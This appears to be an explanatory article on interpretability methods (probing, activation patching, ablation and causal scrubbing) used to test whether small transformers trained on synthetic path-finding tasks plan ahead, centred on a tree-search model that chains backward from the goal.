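# Causal tests of look-ahead in transformers trained on synthetic planning tasks

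## What look-ahead means in a small planning task

In causal tests of look-ahead, researchers alter the internal activity of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, to learn whether it works out later steps of a plan before choosing the next one. These transformers produce their answers one piece at a time, and a correct route through a maze doesn't show whether the network compared several routes or applied a rule of thumb that happened to work. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers on artificial planning problems, where every answer is easy to check and the network is small enough for researchers to study its internal workings. Most of these problems involve finding a path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

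Look-ahead here means computing something about later steps of a plan and using it to choose the next step. A network's activations may contain information about a later step that has no effect on its output. To show that the network uses such information, researchers have to intervene in its computation, for instance by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input.

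### How a transformer produces one prediction

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary language models are words or pieces of words. In most of the graph tasks, each token stands for one node. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, a set of attention heads, moves information between positions. At every position, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at other positions, gives the best matches the most weight, and retrieves a weighted mixture of their contents. A head can therefore look up information, for example by finding where node 8 occurs in the prompt and retrieving what the network has stored there. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position without using information from other positions.

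Both parts add their results to the vector and leave its earlier contents in the sum. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, write the vector at position i after layer ℓ as

x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to it, later layers can read.

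Most language models also use causal masking, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the prompt lists the edges before the goal, the activations at the edge positions therefore cannot depend on the goal. Only positions from the goal onwards can combine information about the edges and the goal.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, predicts one token. The network writes a path by appending each predicted token to the input and running again.

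### Five planning tasks

Brinkmann and colleagues used path-finding in trees. They generated random binary trees of 16 nodes, in which no node has more than two children, and picked a leaf as the goal. The prompt gives the edges in shuffled order, then the goal, then the root, and the network must write the path from root to goal. An eight-node tree in the same format looks like this:

```
8→1, 2→7, 5→3, 1→6, 2→4, 5→2, 3→8 | 6 : 5
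```

The goal is 6 and the root is 5, so the correct continuation is 3, 8, 1, 6. An edge's position in the list does not indicate its position in the tree.

The edges of a directed acyclic graph have a direction and never form a loop, but a node may have several parents, unlike in a tree, so more than one path can lead to the goal. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers such a graph with a start and a goal, and asked only for the next node. They counted an answer as correct if it lay on any path to the goal. Their main models had no causal mask, so every position could attend to every other, which matters when comparing their results with those from trees. The task is equivalent to finding a proof in a very simple logic. In one of their examples, mammals have fur, anything with fur sheds, mammals are warm-blooded, and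 warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice the mammal can shiver, the next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" is also a valid inference, but it doesn't lead to that conclusion.

The star graph is a still simpler problem. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built it from several separate chains of equal length that start at one central node, with the goal at the end of one chain. The network starts at the centre and must write out the chain that leads to the goal. Working backwards from the goal involves no choices, because each node on the way has exactly one edge leading in. Networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction still often failed to learn the task.

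In the maze task, the graph is a grid. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) gives each cell its own token and describes a maze as a list of connected pairs in random order, such as (0,0) with (0,1), followed by the origin and the target. If two neighboring cells are not listed as a pair, there is a wall between them. The network never receives a picture of the maze. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of text. The mazes in both projects contain no loops, so each has only one path from origin to target that doesn't double back.

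Blocksworld is an old test problem in artificial intelligence in which coloured blocks stand in piles and the planner moves one block at a time until the piles match a goal. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) described the starting piles and the goal in text and had the model fill in the colour at each step of a plan of up to six steps. In one example, grey must end up on black, but white is on top of grey, so the plan begins by moving white to the table. This is path-finding too, with each arrangement of the blocks as a node and each legal move as an edge. Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, two language models already trained on broad text. With about seven billion parameters each, they are far larger than Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which has 1.2 million.

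### Which steps need look-ahead

In the eight-node tree above, the first move is a choice between 3 and 2. The edge list permits both, neither is the goal, and both lead to further nodes, so node 5's immediate surroundings don't determine which is correct. After 3, each node has only one outgoing edge, and the path runs through 8 and 1 to 6. A network can produce these last three tokens without any reference to the goal, by finding the latest node in the edge list and copying the node its edge points to. If it guessed the first move and copied the rest, it would solve this tree half the time, and every later token would still be a legal continuation of the one before. Accuracy on the first move at a fork is therefore much better evidence of look-ahead than accuracy averaged over all tokens.

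Longer problems mix the two kinds of move. The sample maze that tilmanr and colleagues print has a solution of 23 moves, from (0,0) to (3,2), and only four of those moves start from a cell with more than one way forward.

One of the four also shows how look-ahead differs from greedy choice, which judges the next step by its immediate merits. At cell (2,1) the path can continue to (3,1) or to (2,0). The correct move is to (2,0), away from the target, with 19 moves still to go after it. A greedy rule that moves closer to the target on the grid would instead pick (3,1), which is next to the target but separated from it by a wall. That branch runs through two more cells to a dead end. Men and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of time: a greedy planner at step t considers only the action at t+1, while a planner with look-ahead also considers actions at t+2 and beyond.

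A network could also choose correctly at a fork by recalling the route through a maze it met many times in training, or the usual answer to a local pattern it met in many mazes. tilmanr and colleagues call the use of such remembered patterns a heuristic and reserve "search" for explicit consideration of possible future steps. They acknowledge that the two lie on a continuum and that a sophisticated search may be hard to distinguish from a crude heuristic that is good enough for mazes.

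### Measuring look-ahead depth

Forks differ in how far ahead a planner must look. Saparov and colleagues measure this with

L = min{ |P|, max_i |S_i| }

where P is the path from the start to the goal, the S_i are the competing paths that leave the start and otherwise share no node with P, and the bars denote length in edges. The formula reflects two ways of settling the choice. A search outwards from the start can continue until it meets the goal, which takes |P| steps. Or it can continue until every competing path has run out, which takes as many steps as the longest of them; since the task guarantees that the goal is reachable, whatever branch remains must be the right one. L is the smaller of the two numbers.

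In the eight-node tree, the path P to the goal, 6, is 5→3→8→1→6, which has four edges. The competing paths, 5→2→7 and 5→2→4, have two edges each, so L = min{4, 2} = 2. After two steps, the search has exhausted the branch through 2 without finding 6, so the answer must be 3. If the goal is 7 instead, P is 5→2→7, which has two edges, and the competitor is the four-edge branch through 3. The path 5→2→4 no longer counts because it shares node 2 with P. L is again 2, but now because the search reaches the goal before the other branch ends. If the goal is 6 and node 4 is moved from below 2 to below 7, the wrong branch grows to three edges and L rises to 3.

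On a star graph with equal chains, L is the length of a chain, and no branch can be identified as right or wrong before its end. The same calculation works at any later fork, with the current node in place of the start. At the four forks in the sample maze, the depths are 1, 4, 3 and 1.

L is a property of the problem and does not specify how a network solves it. A short wrong branch does not help a network that works backwards from the goal. In the eight-node tree, such a network would have to trace 6 to 1, 1 to 8 and 8 to 3 to find the answer. That takes |P| − 1 lookups, whatever the size of the branch through 2. A low L therefore does not guarantee that a problem is easy for every method.

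### Why the number of layers matters

Those three backward lookups have to happen in order, because a head cannot look up the parent of 8 until an earlier lookup has produced 8. All attention heads in a layer read the same version of the residual stream, so a lookup that depends on another's result must happen in a later layer. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform in one forward pass.

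Brinkmann and colleagues' network has six layers. It uses the first to join the two ends of each edge, which leaves five for moving up the tree, one edge per layer. Five layers are enough for the eight-node tree but not for one of the 16-node prompts they display, where the goal is nine edges below the root and so eight edges below the correct first move. L for that prompt is 6, since the only competing branch has six edges.

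A network can get past this limit by working in parallel. Different positions can trace different parts of the graph in the same layer, and later layers can join the pieces. Saparov and colleagues point out that if each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges two such sets, the sets can in theory double in size at every layer, so search depth can grow exponentially with the number of layers. tilmanr and colleagues had expected similar parallel work in mazes, because a network with fewer layers than the path has steps must handle several steps at once.

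The other way around the limit is to write intermediate steps into the output, as language models do in a chain of thought. Each written token starts a new forward pass, which can build on the tokens before it. A network that must answer with the path itself has no intermediate steps to use when choosing the first move, so it must compute that move in a single pass.

### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the weights

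All of this assumes that the prompt contains the graph. It does in the tree, acyclic-graph, star and maze experiments, and the graph changes from one example to the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the shape of the star fixed within an experiment but drew new node labels and shuffled the edges for each example. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of the possible labelled trees with 16 nodes, and tested on trees that were not in the training set. The weights therefore cannot store the routes, but they can store a procedure for finding paths or a shortcut that resembles one.

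In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite case. They trained the network on paths through a single directed graph, each preceded by its source and target. At test time the prompt contains only a source and a target, with no edge list, so any information about the edges must come from the network's weights. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same setup.

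For a fixed graph, Wang and colleagues describe an ideal procedure that uses two tables. The adjacency matrix A has A(i,k) = 1 if an edge runs from i to k. The reachability matrix R has R(t,k) = 1 if some path leads from k to t. At node i with target t, the procedure picks any k for which both entries are 1. They prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can approximate this procedure as closely as desired, provided its vectors are large enough for the number of nodes. During the forward pass, the network adds a stored score for "k follows i" to a stored score for "k leads to t", so it doesn't trace the path, and the path's length makes no difference.

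The network uses the entry R(t,k), which is information about later steps, to choose the next step. But it retrieves that information from a stored table, so success on a fixed graph is closer to recall than to look-ahead. The table also has gaps. Wang and colleagues show that ordinary training records k as leading to t only if k appeared, after the source, on a training path whose target was t. Suppose the training data contain a→b→c and c→d→e but no path that joins them. The table then doesn't record b as leading to e, so the network has no basis for choosing b on the way from a to e. In their experiments, accuracy dropped significantly on pairs connected only by joining segments of different training paths.

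Blocksworld falls between the two cases. The prompt gives the starting piles and the goal, which vary. The rules for moving blocks stay the same throughout training, so the graph of arrangements for a given set of blocks does too. A model could work out the consequences of each move from the current piles, or it could have learned which moves usually follow which arrangements.

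## How interventions test a claim about look-ahead

Correct answers alone don't show how a network chose its moves, so researchers look inside it. What they find may support any of three claims. The weakest is that the activations contain information about a later step, so a separate classifier can predict that step from them. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so changing it changes the output. The strongest claim, look-ahead, is that the network uses the information, as information about a later step, to choose the present one.

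*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two examples that separate these claims. In the first, a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict many later numbers from the model's activations, but the task requires no planning. In the second, a language model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. In that case, the model uses the representation, but not to choose the next word, "is", which can be predicted without knowing the capital.

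Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only if a model's representation of a later word causes that word and also shapes the words leading up to it, as when a planned "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its formal definition. In path-finding, the move at a fork corresponds to "an" because it is the earlier output that a planned later step should shape.

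### What a linear probe detects

A linear probe tests the weakest claim about look-ahead. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the vector x at one position and layer, and train a simple classifier, softmax(Wx + b), to predict some fact from it. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the eight-node tree, where the path to the goal runs 5→3→8→1→6, researchers might train a probe to predict the second move, 8, before the network has written the first, 3.

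A probe can succeed without planning in the network. The last node on every route is the goal, which the prompt names, so a probe for the last step only has to find a copy of the goal. The other steps also follow from the prompt, so a sufficiently complex classifier could find the route by itself from activations that merely store the edges and the goal. Restricting the probe to a linear function reduces this risk, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it. But even a linear probe can rely on correlations, such as one between the target's position in a maze and the direction of a later move.

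Comparisons help to rule out other explanations for a probe's success. Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to name both ends of an edge from the vector at its second node. The probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, so that layer must have added the missing information to the vector. Researchers can also train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its accuracy on the real labels may reflect the probe's own capacity more than the network's representations.

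None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations may hold "leftover" information that no later computation uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a clear case in rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes at the line break could predict the rhyme word of the second line before the model had begun that line. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples. The same replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which still relied on the last word of the first line.

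A probe's failure to find information also doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for individual objects affected the answer even though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from these vectors, but the vectors had little effect on the answer.

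### Activation patching on a small tree

To test whether the network uses an activation, researchers need two prompts with different correct answers. The eight-node tree provides a pair if only the goal changes:

```
clean:      8→1, 2→7, 5→3, 1→6, 2→4, 5→2, 3→8 | 6 : 5
corrupted:  8→1, 2→7, 5→3, 1→6, 2→4, 5→2, 3→8 | 7 : 5
```

The correct first move is 3 in the clean prompt and 2 in the corrupted one. Activation patching then takes four steps:

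1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save one activation, say the output of the attention head in layer 3 at the final position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite that one activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Compare the outputs.

Brinkmann and colleagues measure the output with the logit difference,

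LD(r, r′) = Logit(r) − Logit(r′)

where r is the clean answer, r′ is the corrupted answer, and a logit is the score that the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Suppose that LD(3, 2) is +4 on the clean prompt, which means odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of 3, and −4 on the corrupted prompt. If the patch raises it from −4 to +2, it has restored six of the eight units, or 75%.

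*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' scores. This measure detects partial effects and ignores changes that raise both scores equally. However, a patch that only breaks the computation may give 3 and 2 equal scores, which moves the difference from −4 to 0 and looks like a 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately.

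The choice of prompts determines what a patch can find. With the pair above, even a component that only copies the goal can have an effect. A narrower pair keeps the goal and exchanges nodes 7 and 8 in two of the edges:

```
clean:      8→1, 2→7, 5→3, 1→6, 2→4, 5→2, 3→8 | 6 : 5
corrupted:  8→1, 2→8, 5→3, 1→6, 2→4, 5→2, 3→7 | 6 : 5
```

Node 8 and its descendants are now attached to node 2, so the correct first move changes from 3 to 2. A network that works backwards from the goal would still go from 6 to 1 to 8. The two runs would differ only in the last lookup, which finds the parent of 8. Patching the earlier lookups should therefore have no effect, even though the answer depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts like this one for finding components, and a much wider range of prompts for confirming an explanation of the whole mechanism.

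### Necessary and sufficient components

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean activation is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that receives input from A and B why the results can differ:

| How C works | One clean input copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted input copied into the clean run |
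|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| C needs only one of them | The answer returns | No effect |

Both arrangements are plausible in path-finding. Looking up a parent requires both the current node and the edge leading into it, but a network that searched from the goal and the root at the same time might need only one search to succeed.

A component can be sufficient to restore the correct answer without being the whole mechanism. For example, patching in the clean output of the head that finds node 3 restores the answer even if every earlier lookup stays corrupted, because that output already contains the result of those lookups. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, therefore tests a proposed group of heads together. It runs the model on an altered prompt while fixing every attention head's output to its value on the original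 prompt, and the model still favours the original answer. When only the proposed heads are allowed to change with the altered prompt, the logit difference comes close to its value in a normal run on that prompt.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's usual contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs. Resampling ablation, a form of activation patching, replaces it with the component's output on another input.

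Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different things from a component's output. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and zero ablation removes any constant that the component always adds, which may be the only reason the component matters. Mean ablation preserves the constant, but if the component stores the identity of a node, its average blends many nodes and may resemble none of them. Resampling supplies a realistic value with the wrong content, so the network may produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

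Researchers can also ablate something narrower than a component. In amnesic probing, they remove only the information that a probe has found and check whether behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this must remove all of the target information and leave other information intact. Otherwise, behaviour may stay the same because some target information remains, or change greatly because other information was damaged. In their Blocksworld study, Men and colleagues blocked attention to chosen positions.

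Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time, which let them look for important operations without assuming an algorithm beforehand. They set each weight to zero and, separately, raised it to the largest value in its row, then checked whether the score of the network's original prediction fell. They included the raised weights because some positions attended strongly to every token except one, and the low weight on that token carried the information.

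### Causal scrubbing

An ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes. Causal scrubbing tests a specific account of the contribution. If the head in layer 3 does nothing except write the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. In the eight-node tree this node is 8. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on another tree where 8 is also two edges above the goal, but where the rest may differ, and measures how much performance survives:

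L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_random the loss of a network that gives every token the same score, and L_scrubbed the loss after the replacements. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, so lower is better. A score of 1 means the replacements leave the loss unchanged, 0 means the network with replacements does no better than uniform guessing, and a negative score means it does worse. Brinkmann and colleagues used this test on their account of tree path-finding, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on short paths.

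If the model loss is 0.01, the random loss is 3.5 and the scrubbed loss is 0.10, the score is (0.10 − 3.5) / (0.01 − 3.5), or about 0.97. This score is nearly perfect even though the loss has risen tenfold and the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 99% to about 90%. The average could also hide a small group of failures. If 97% of the prompts kept their loss of 0.01, the other 3% would have a loss of about 3, little better than guessing. Separate scores for different path lengths would help to reveal such a group.

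A component that the network doesn't use will also score high, because replacing its output never lowers performance. The test is informative only if substituting an output from an unrelated tree does lower performance.

### Changing a later step

To support a claim of look-ahead, an experiment should change what the network represents about a later step and check whether its present choice changes accordingly. In the eight-node tree, a researcher could take the layer 3 head that supposedly holds 8 and replace its output with its output on another tree, where it should hold 7 and the correct first move is 4. If the network is tracing a path back from the goal, the next layer should look up 7 in the original edge list and find 2→7, and the network should choose 2. If the head had instead stored a finished answer, the network would choose 4, and if the head's output did not matter, it would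 still choose 3. The network's choice of move is therefore much more informative than a drop in accuracy, which could have many causes.

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, ran a related experiment on LEHD, a transformer that plans short tours through a set of points. They took its favourite next point, a, and its second choice, a′. They forced it to choose a′ and let it continue, which showed where it would go afterwards. Then they returned to the original decision and strengthened the representations of the points that came two to five steps ahead on the alternative route, using directions found by probes. They did not touch the representations of a or a′. The outcome was the change in the model's preference between the two:

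ΔG = [z_steered(a′) − z_steered(a)] − [z_clean(a′) − z_clean(a)]

where z is a point's score. For comparison, they also steered in random directions of equal size and steered points from other, randomly chosen steps. They interpret the results as evidence that the representations of future points play a role in LEHD's present decision. Points two to five steps along a route probably also lie closer to a′ than points from random later steps do, however, so these comparisons may not fully separate a planned sequence from a general attraction to that area.

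### How interventions can mislead

Any of these interventions can put the network into a state that no real input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network answer A, so the test appears to succeed. But for one of the two B inputs, the answer changes only because the addition activates a unit that no real input activates. The experiment therefore shows little about how the network normally recognises A.

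A test can still be valid when an intervention produces unnatural activations, since the unnatural part may not affect later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, repeating the intervention in different contexts, and moving the activations back into the natural range where possible. They also trained the intervention itself to produce more natural activations. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without a loss of accuracy, but they caution that a smaller distance does not rule out active hidden pathways.

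Patches from other valid prompts, which Zhang and Nanda recommend, are safer than zeros or random noise, but they can still create unnatural combinations. In the test with node 7 above, for example, the network would hold a trace from 6 to 1 to 7 that conflicts with its own edge list. Edits to individual features, which Spies, Edwards and colleagues made in their maze models, carry the same risk.

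A test can also miss a component that matters if another component compensates when the first is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would show only about 30% of the component's original contribution. Denoising can help because it finds components that are sufficient on their own. Patching several components together can also help. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from replacing any single attention head at the line break, and almost none from replacing the top three. Replacing five at once changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. Those heads may back one another up, or each may contribute too little to change a sampled rhyme without the others.

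Very broad patches have the opposite problem, because they succeed whatever the mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that copying every position of a layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided that the two inputs line up token by token. The same holds for copying the final position after the last layer. Even a single-vector patch can be too broad. In the eight-node tree, once layer 4 has found node 3, copying the vector at the final position transfers the finished answer. The usual remedy is to start with whole vectors and narrow the patch down to single heads. Path patching is narrower still, because it lets a changed output reach only one chosen later component. It can show, for instance, whether the layer 3 head gives layer 4 a node to look up or affects the answer directly.

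Narrow patches can also mislead. Researchers often patch one direction in activation space and train that direction to have the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero.

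We can patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction appears to be where the network stores its input, but the patch left the third unit unchanged. The output changed because the patch used variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

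They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Patching a learned direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. To correct for this, they split the direction into the part that the layer's output weights map to zero and the part that affects the output, then patch only the second part. This reduced the effect in the MLP layer to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream that they consider genuine, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

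Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. In one of their tests, on the final state of a small language model judging film reviews, patching the learned direction moved the output about three times as far as patching the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's actual effect instead of training it to produce a larger one. They advise against treating a larger effect as stronger evidence, and against concluding that a network uses a place where only the learned patch works.

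The split into ignored and transmitted parts exposes the misleading direction in the three-unit example, whereas comparing effect sizes would not, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues defend effects of this kind as potentially meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of axes in their three-unit network would make the misleading direction the genuine one, but they argue that in a real transformer such a change would have to mix activations from separate components.

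## Backward chaining from the goal

Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so a planner that works backward from the goal never has to choose between branches. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network plans this way, using a procedure called backward chaining. It starts at the goal and moves up one edge at a time until it reaches the current node, all within a single forward pass, before it writes the next node.

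The network has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it got every node of the path right in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

### Climbing one edge per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues use the following tree as an example, with node 9 as the goal and node 10 as the root:

```
10
├── 3
│   ├── 7
│   │   ├── 6 ── 13
│   │   └── 5
│   └── 1 ── 15 ── 9  (goal)
└── 14
    ├── 4 ── 0
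    │        ├── 2
    │        └── 11
    └── 8 ── 12
```

The correct path is 10, 3, 1, 15, 9. At the root, the network has to choose between 3 and 14, both of which lead to several more nodes.

The first layer prepares the information that the later layers need. For every edge in the list, its attention head copies the first node onto the position of the second, so the position of 9 in the edge 15→9 then contains both 15 and 9. The head also copies the goal, 9, to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction.

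The later layers then climb the tree from that last position:

| Layer | Edge that the head finds | Node that it writes at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 15→9 | 15 |
| 3 | 1→15 | 1 |
| 4 | 3→1 | 3 |
| 5 | 10→3 | 10 (the current node) |

The climb has now reached the current node, and the node it visited just before that, 3, is the correct next move. Because the goal is four edges away, the head in layer 6 does not look up another parent. The network outputs 3 and begins a new forward pass with 3 as the current node. It doesn't have to store the route between passes because it can climb from 9 again, this time over three edges.

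Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that climb from the goal deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node the previous layer wrote, finds the edge leading into it, and copies the node at the edge's other end. This is roughly the reverse of an induction head, a type of attention head that researchers had already found in language models. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B, whereas a deduction head starts with B and retrieves A. It can do so only because the first layer has already placed A at B's position.

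Only layers 2 to 6 of the six-layer network climb, one edge each, so a forward pass can trace back at most five edges from the goal. On a path of eight edges, backward chaining therefore can't determine the first move. Once the network has written three correct nodes, the goal is five edges away, and backward chaining alone can determine the remaining moves.

By layer 5 the last position has received 9, 15, 1, 3 and 10. The network must output 3, but Brinkmann and colleagues do not trace how it selects 3 from these five numbers.

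### Evidence from probes and weights

The probe for edges scored 1.00 after the first layer at the second node of each edge. At the first node, its score barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.19, because causal masking prevents that position from attending to the second node. Another probe, for the goal at the positions where the network writes its path, scored 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. These results agree with the claim that the first layer joins the edges and copies the goal.

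Brinkmann and colleagues also examined the weights of the first two heads. The layer 1 head attends most to the preceding position when it is at the second node of an edge, and attends to the goal from the goal's position onwards. The layer 2 head matches the copied goal with the same node where it appears at the end of an edge. They could not read the later heads in the same way, because the MLPs between the layers transform the information before it reaches those heads.

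To follow the climb, they replaced the last few layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node from the activations of the last remaining layer. By varying how many layers they replaced, they could mark the network's best available prediction after each layer on the tree. This is a form of probing, so it doesn't show that the network itself uses the information the map picks up.

### Swapping head outputs between trees

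The main causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which tests the hypothesis that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal and that nothing else about the tree affects its output. If this is right, the network in the example above should still choose 3 when the layer 3 head's output is replaced with its output on another tree that has node 1 two edges above the goal, even if that tree has a different correct next move.

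Brinkmann and colleagues applied this test to each head and grouped the results by path length. On paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This rules out several alternatives. If the layer 3 head had already stored the next move, the replacement would often have carried the other tree's next move into the original run. If its output had depended on the shape of the surrounding branches, the replacement would have introduced information about the wrong branches.

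On paths longer than five edges, the hypothesis still described the heads in the first four layers well, but it failed for the heads in the last two. When the outputs of these two heads were replaced with those from another tree, the network often made wrong predictions with high confidence, which can push its score below that of uniform guessing. The outputs must therefore contain something besides the node four or five edges above the goal. On long paths, the two heads combine the climb from the goal with partial paths stored at other positions, called register tokens, and with a simpler rule for avoiding dead ends.

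The near-perfect scores on short paths don't show that every head is used, because an unused head would also pass this test. If the goal is two edges away, for example, the network doesn't need five lookups, so the later heads may score well because they are unused. Paths of four and five edges are a harder test because almost every head has a lookup to perform. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report a matching control for short paths in which the second tree has a *different* node at the relevant height. However, the heads can't all be irrelevant, because the last position can only receive information about the edges through attention, and each layer has only one head.

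The experiment also does not redirect the climb, because it replaces one representation of node 1 with another representation of the same node. The test proposed earlier would substitute a different node. The scrubbing results are still good evidence for look-ahead, because the swapped outputs represent nodes that come later in the plan, and the network depends on them to choose the present move.

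### A fallback for longer paths

Brinkmann and colleagues found a simpler rule, which they call one-step lookahead. Among the current node's children, the last two layers raise the scores of those that have children of their own, relative to those that are leaves. This helps when the goal is too far away for the network to find the complete route.

The two heads attend to the end of every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its first node and lowers the score of its second. Any node already on the path also lowers its own score, which makes the network less likely to return to it.

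Suppose that the current node is 7 in the example tree, and that each edge changes a score by exactly one point. The true sizes differ, but the tally shows how the rule works:

| Node | Change from the edge into it | Change from the edges out of it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, a child of 7 with one child | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5, a child of 7 with no children | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13, a leaf elsewhere in the tree | −1 | 0 | −1 |
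| 15, a node elsewhere with one child | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 14, a node elsewhere with two children | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Node 6 scores higher than its sibling, 5, because 5 has no children. Most nodes that aren't children of 7 receive no net increase, since the edge into each of them lowers its score and cancels the gain. Node 14 is an exception, and it ties with 6 even though it is an illegal move from 7. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the cancellation as only approximate, so either the actual weights or information from elsewhere in the network must break such ties.

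At some forks, this rule is guaranteed to be right. If the goal is at least two edges away, a child without children can't lead to it, so the other child must be correct. The look-ahead depth at these forks is 1, because the wrong branch ends after one edge. The rule doesn't help at the root of the example tree, where 3 and 14 both have two children. It can also favour the wrong move, such as 6 when the network is at 7 and the goal is 5. Backward chaining has to override the rule there, which is easy because the goal is only one edge away.

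The rule works better on long paths because of how the researchers built the data. A path with 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves two for all the wrong branches, so those branches will often be single leaves. Many forks on long paths therefore need very little look-ahead, and the network's high accuracy on these paths is weaker evidence of deep look-ahead than it first appears.

Most of the evidence for the fallback is descriptive. Probes at the last position could not identify the current node's children after layer 4 (F1 score of 0.00), but the score rose to 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The scores for identifying whether those children were leaves were 0.00, 0.50 and 0.96. This timing fits the claim that the last two heads find this information, but it doesn't show that the information affects the choice. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the rule by studying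 these heads' weights and calculating how much each edge contributed to the output scores in one example. That calculation describes a route by which the heads can influence the output, but it doesn't involve intervening on that route.

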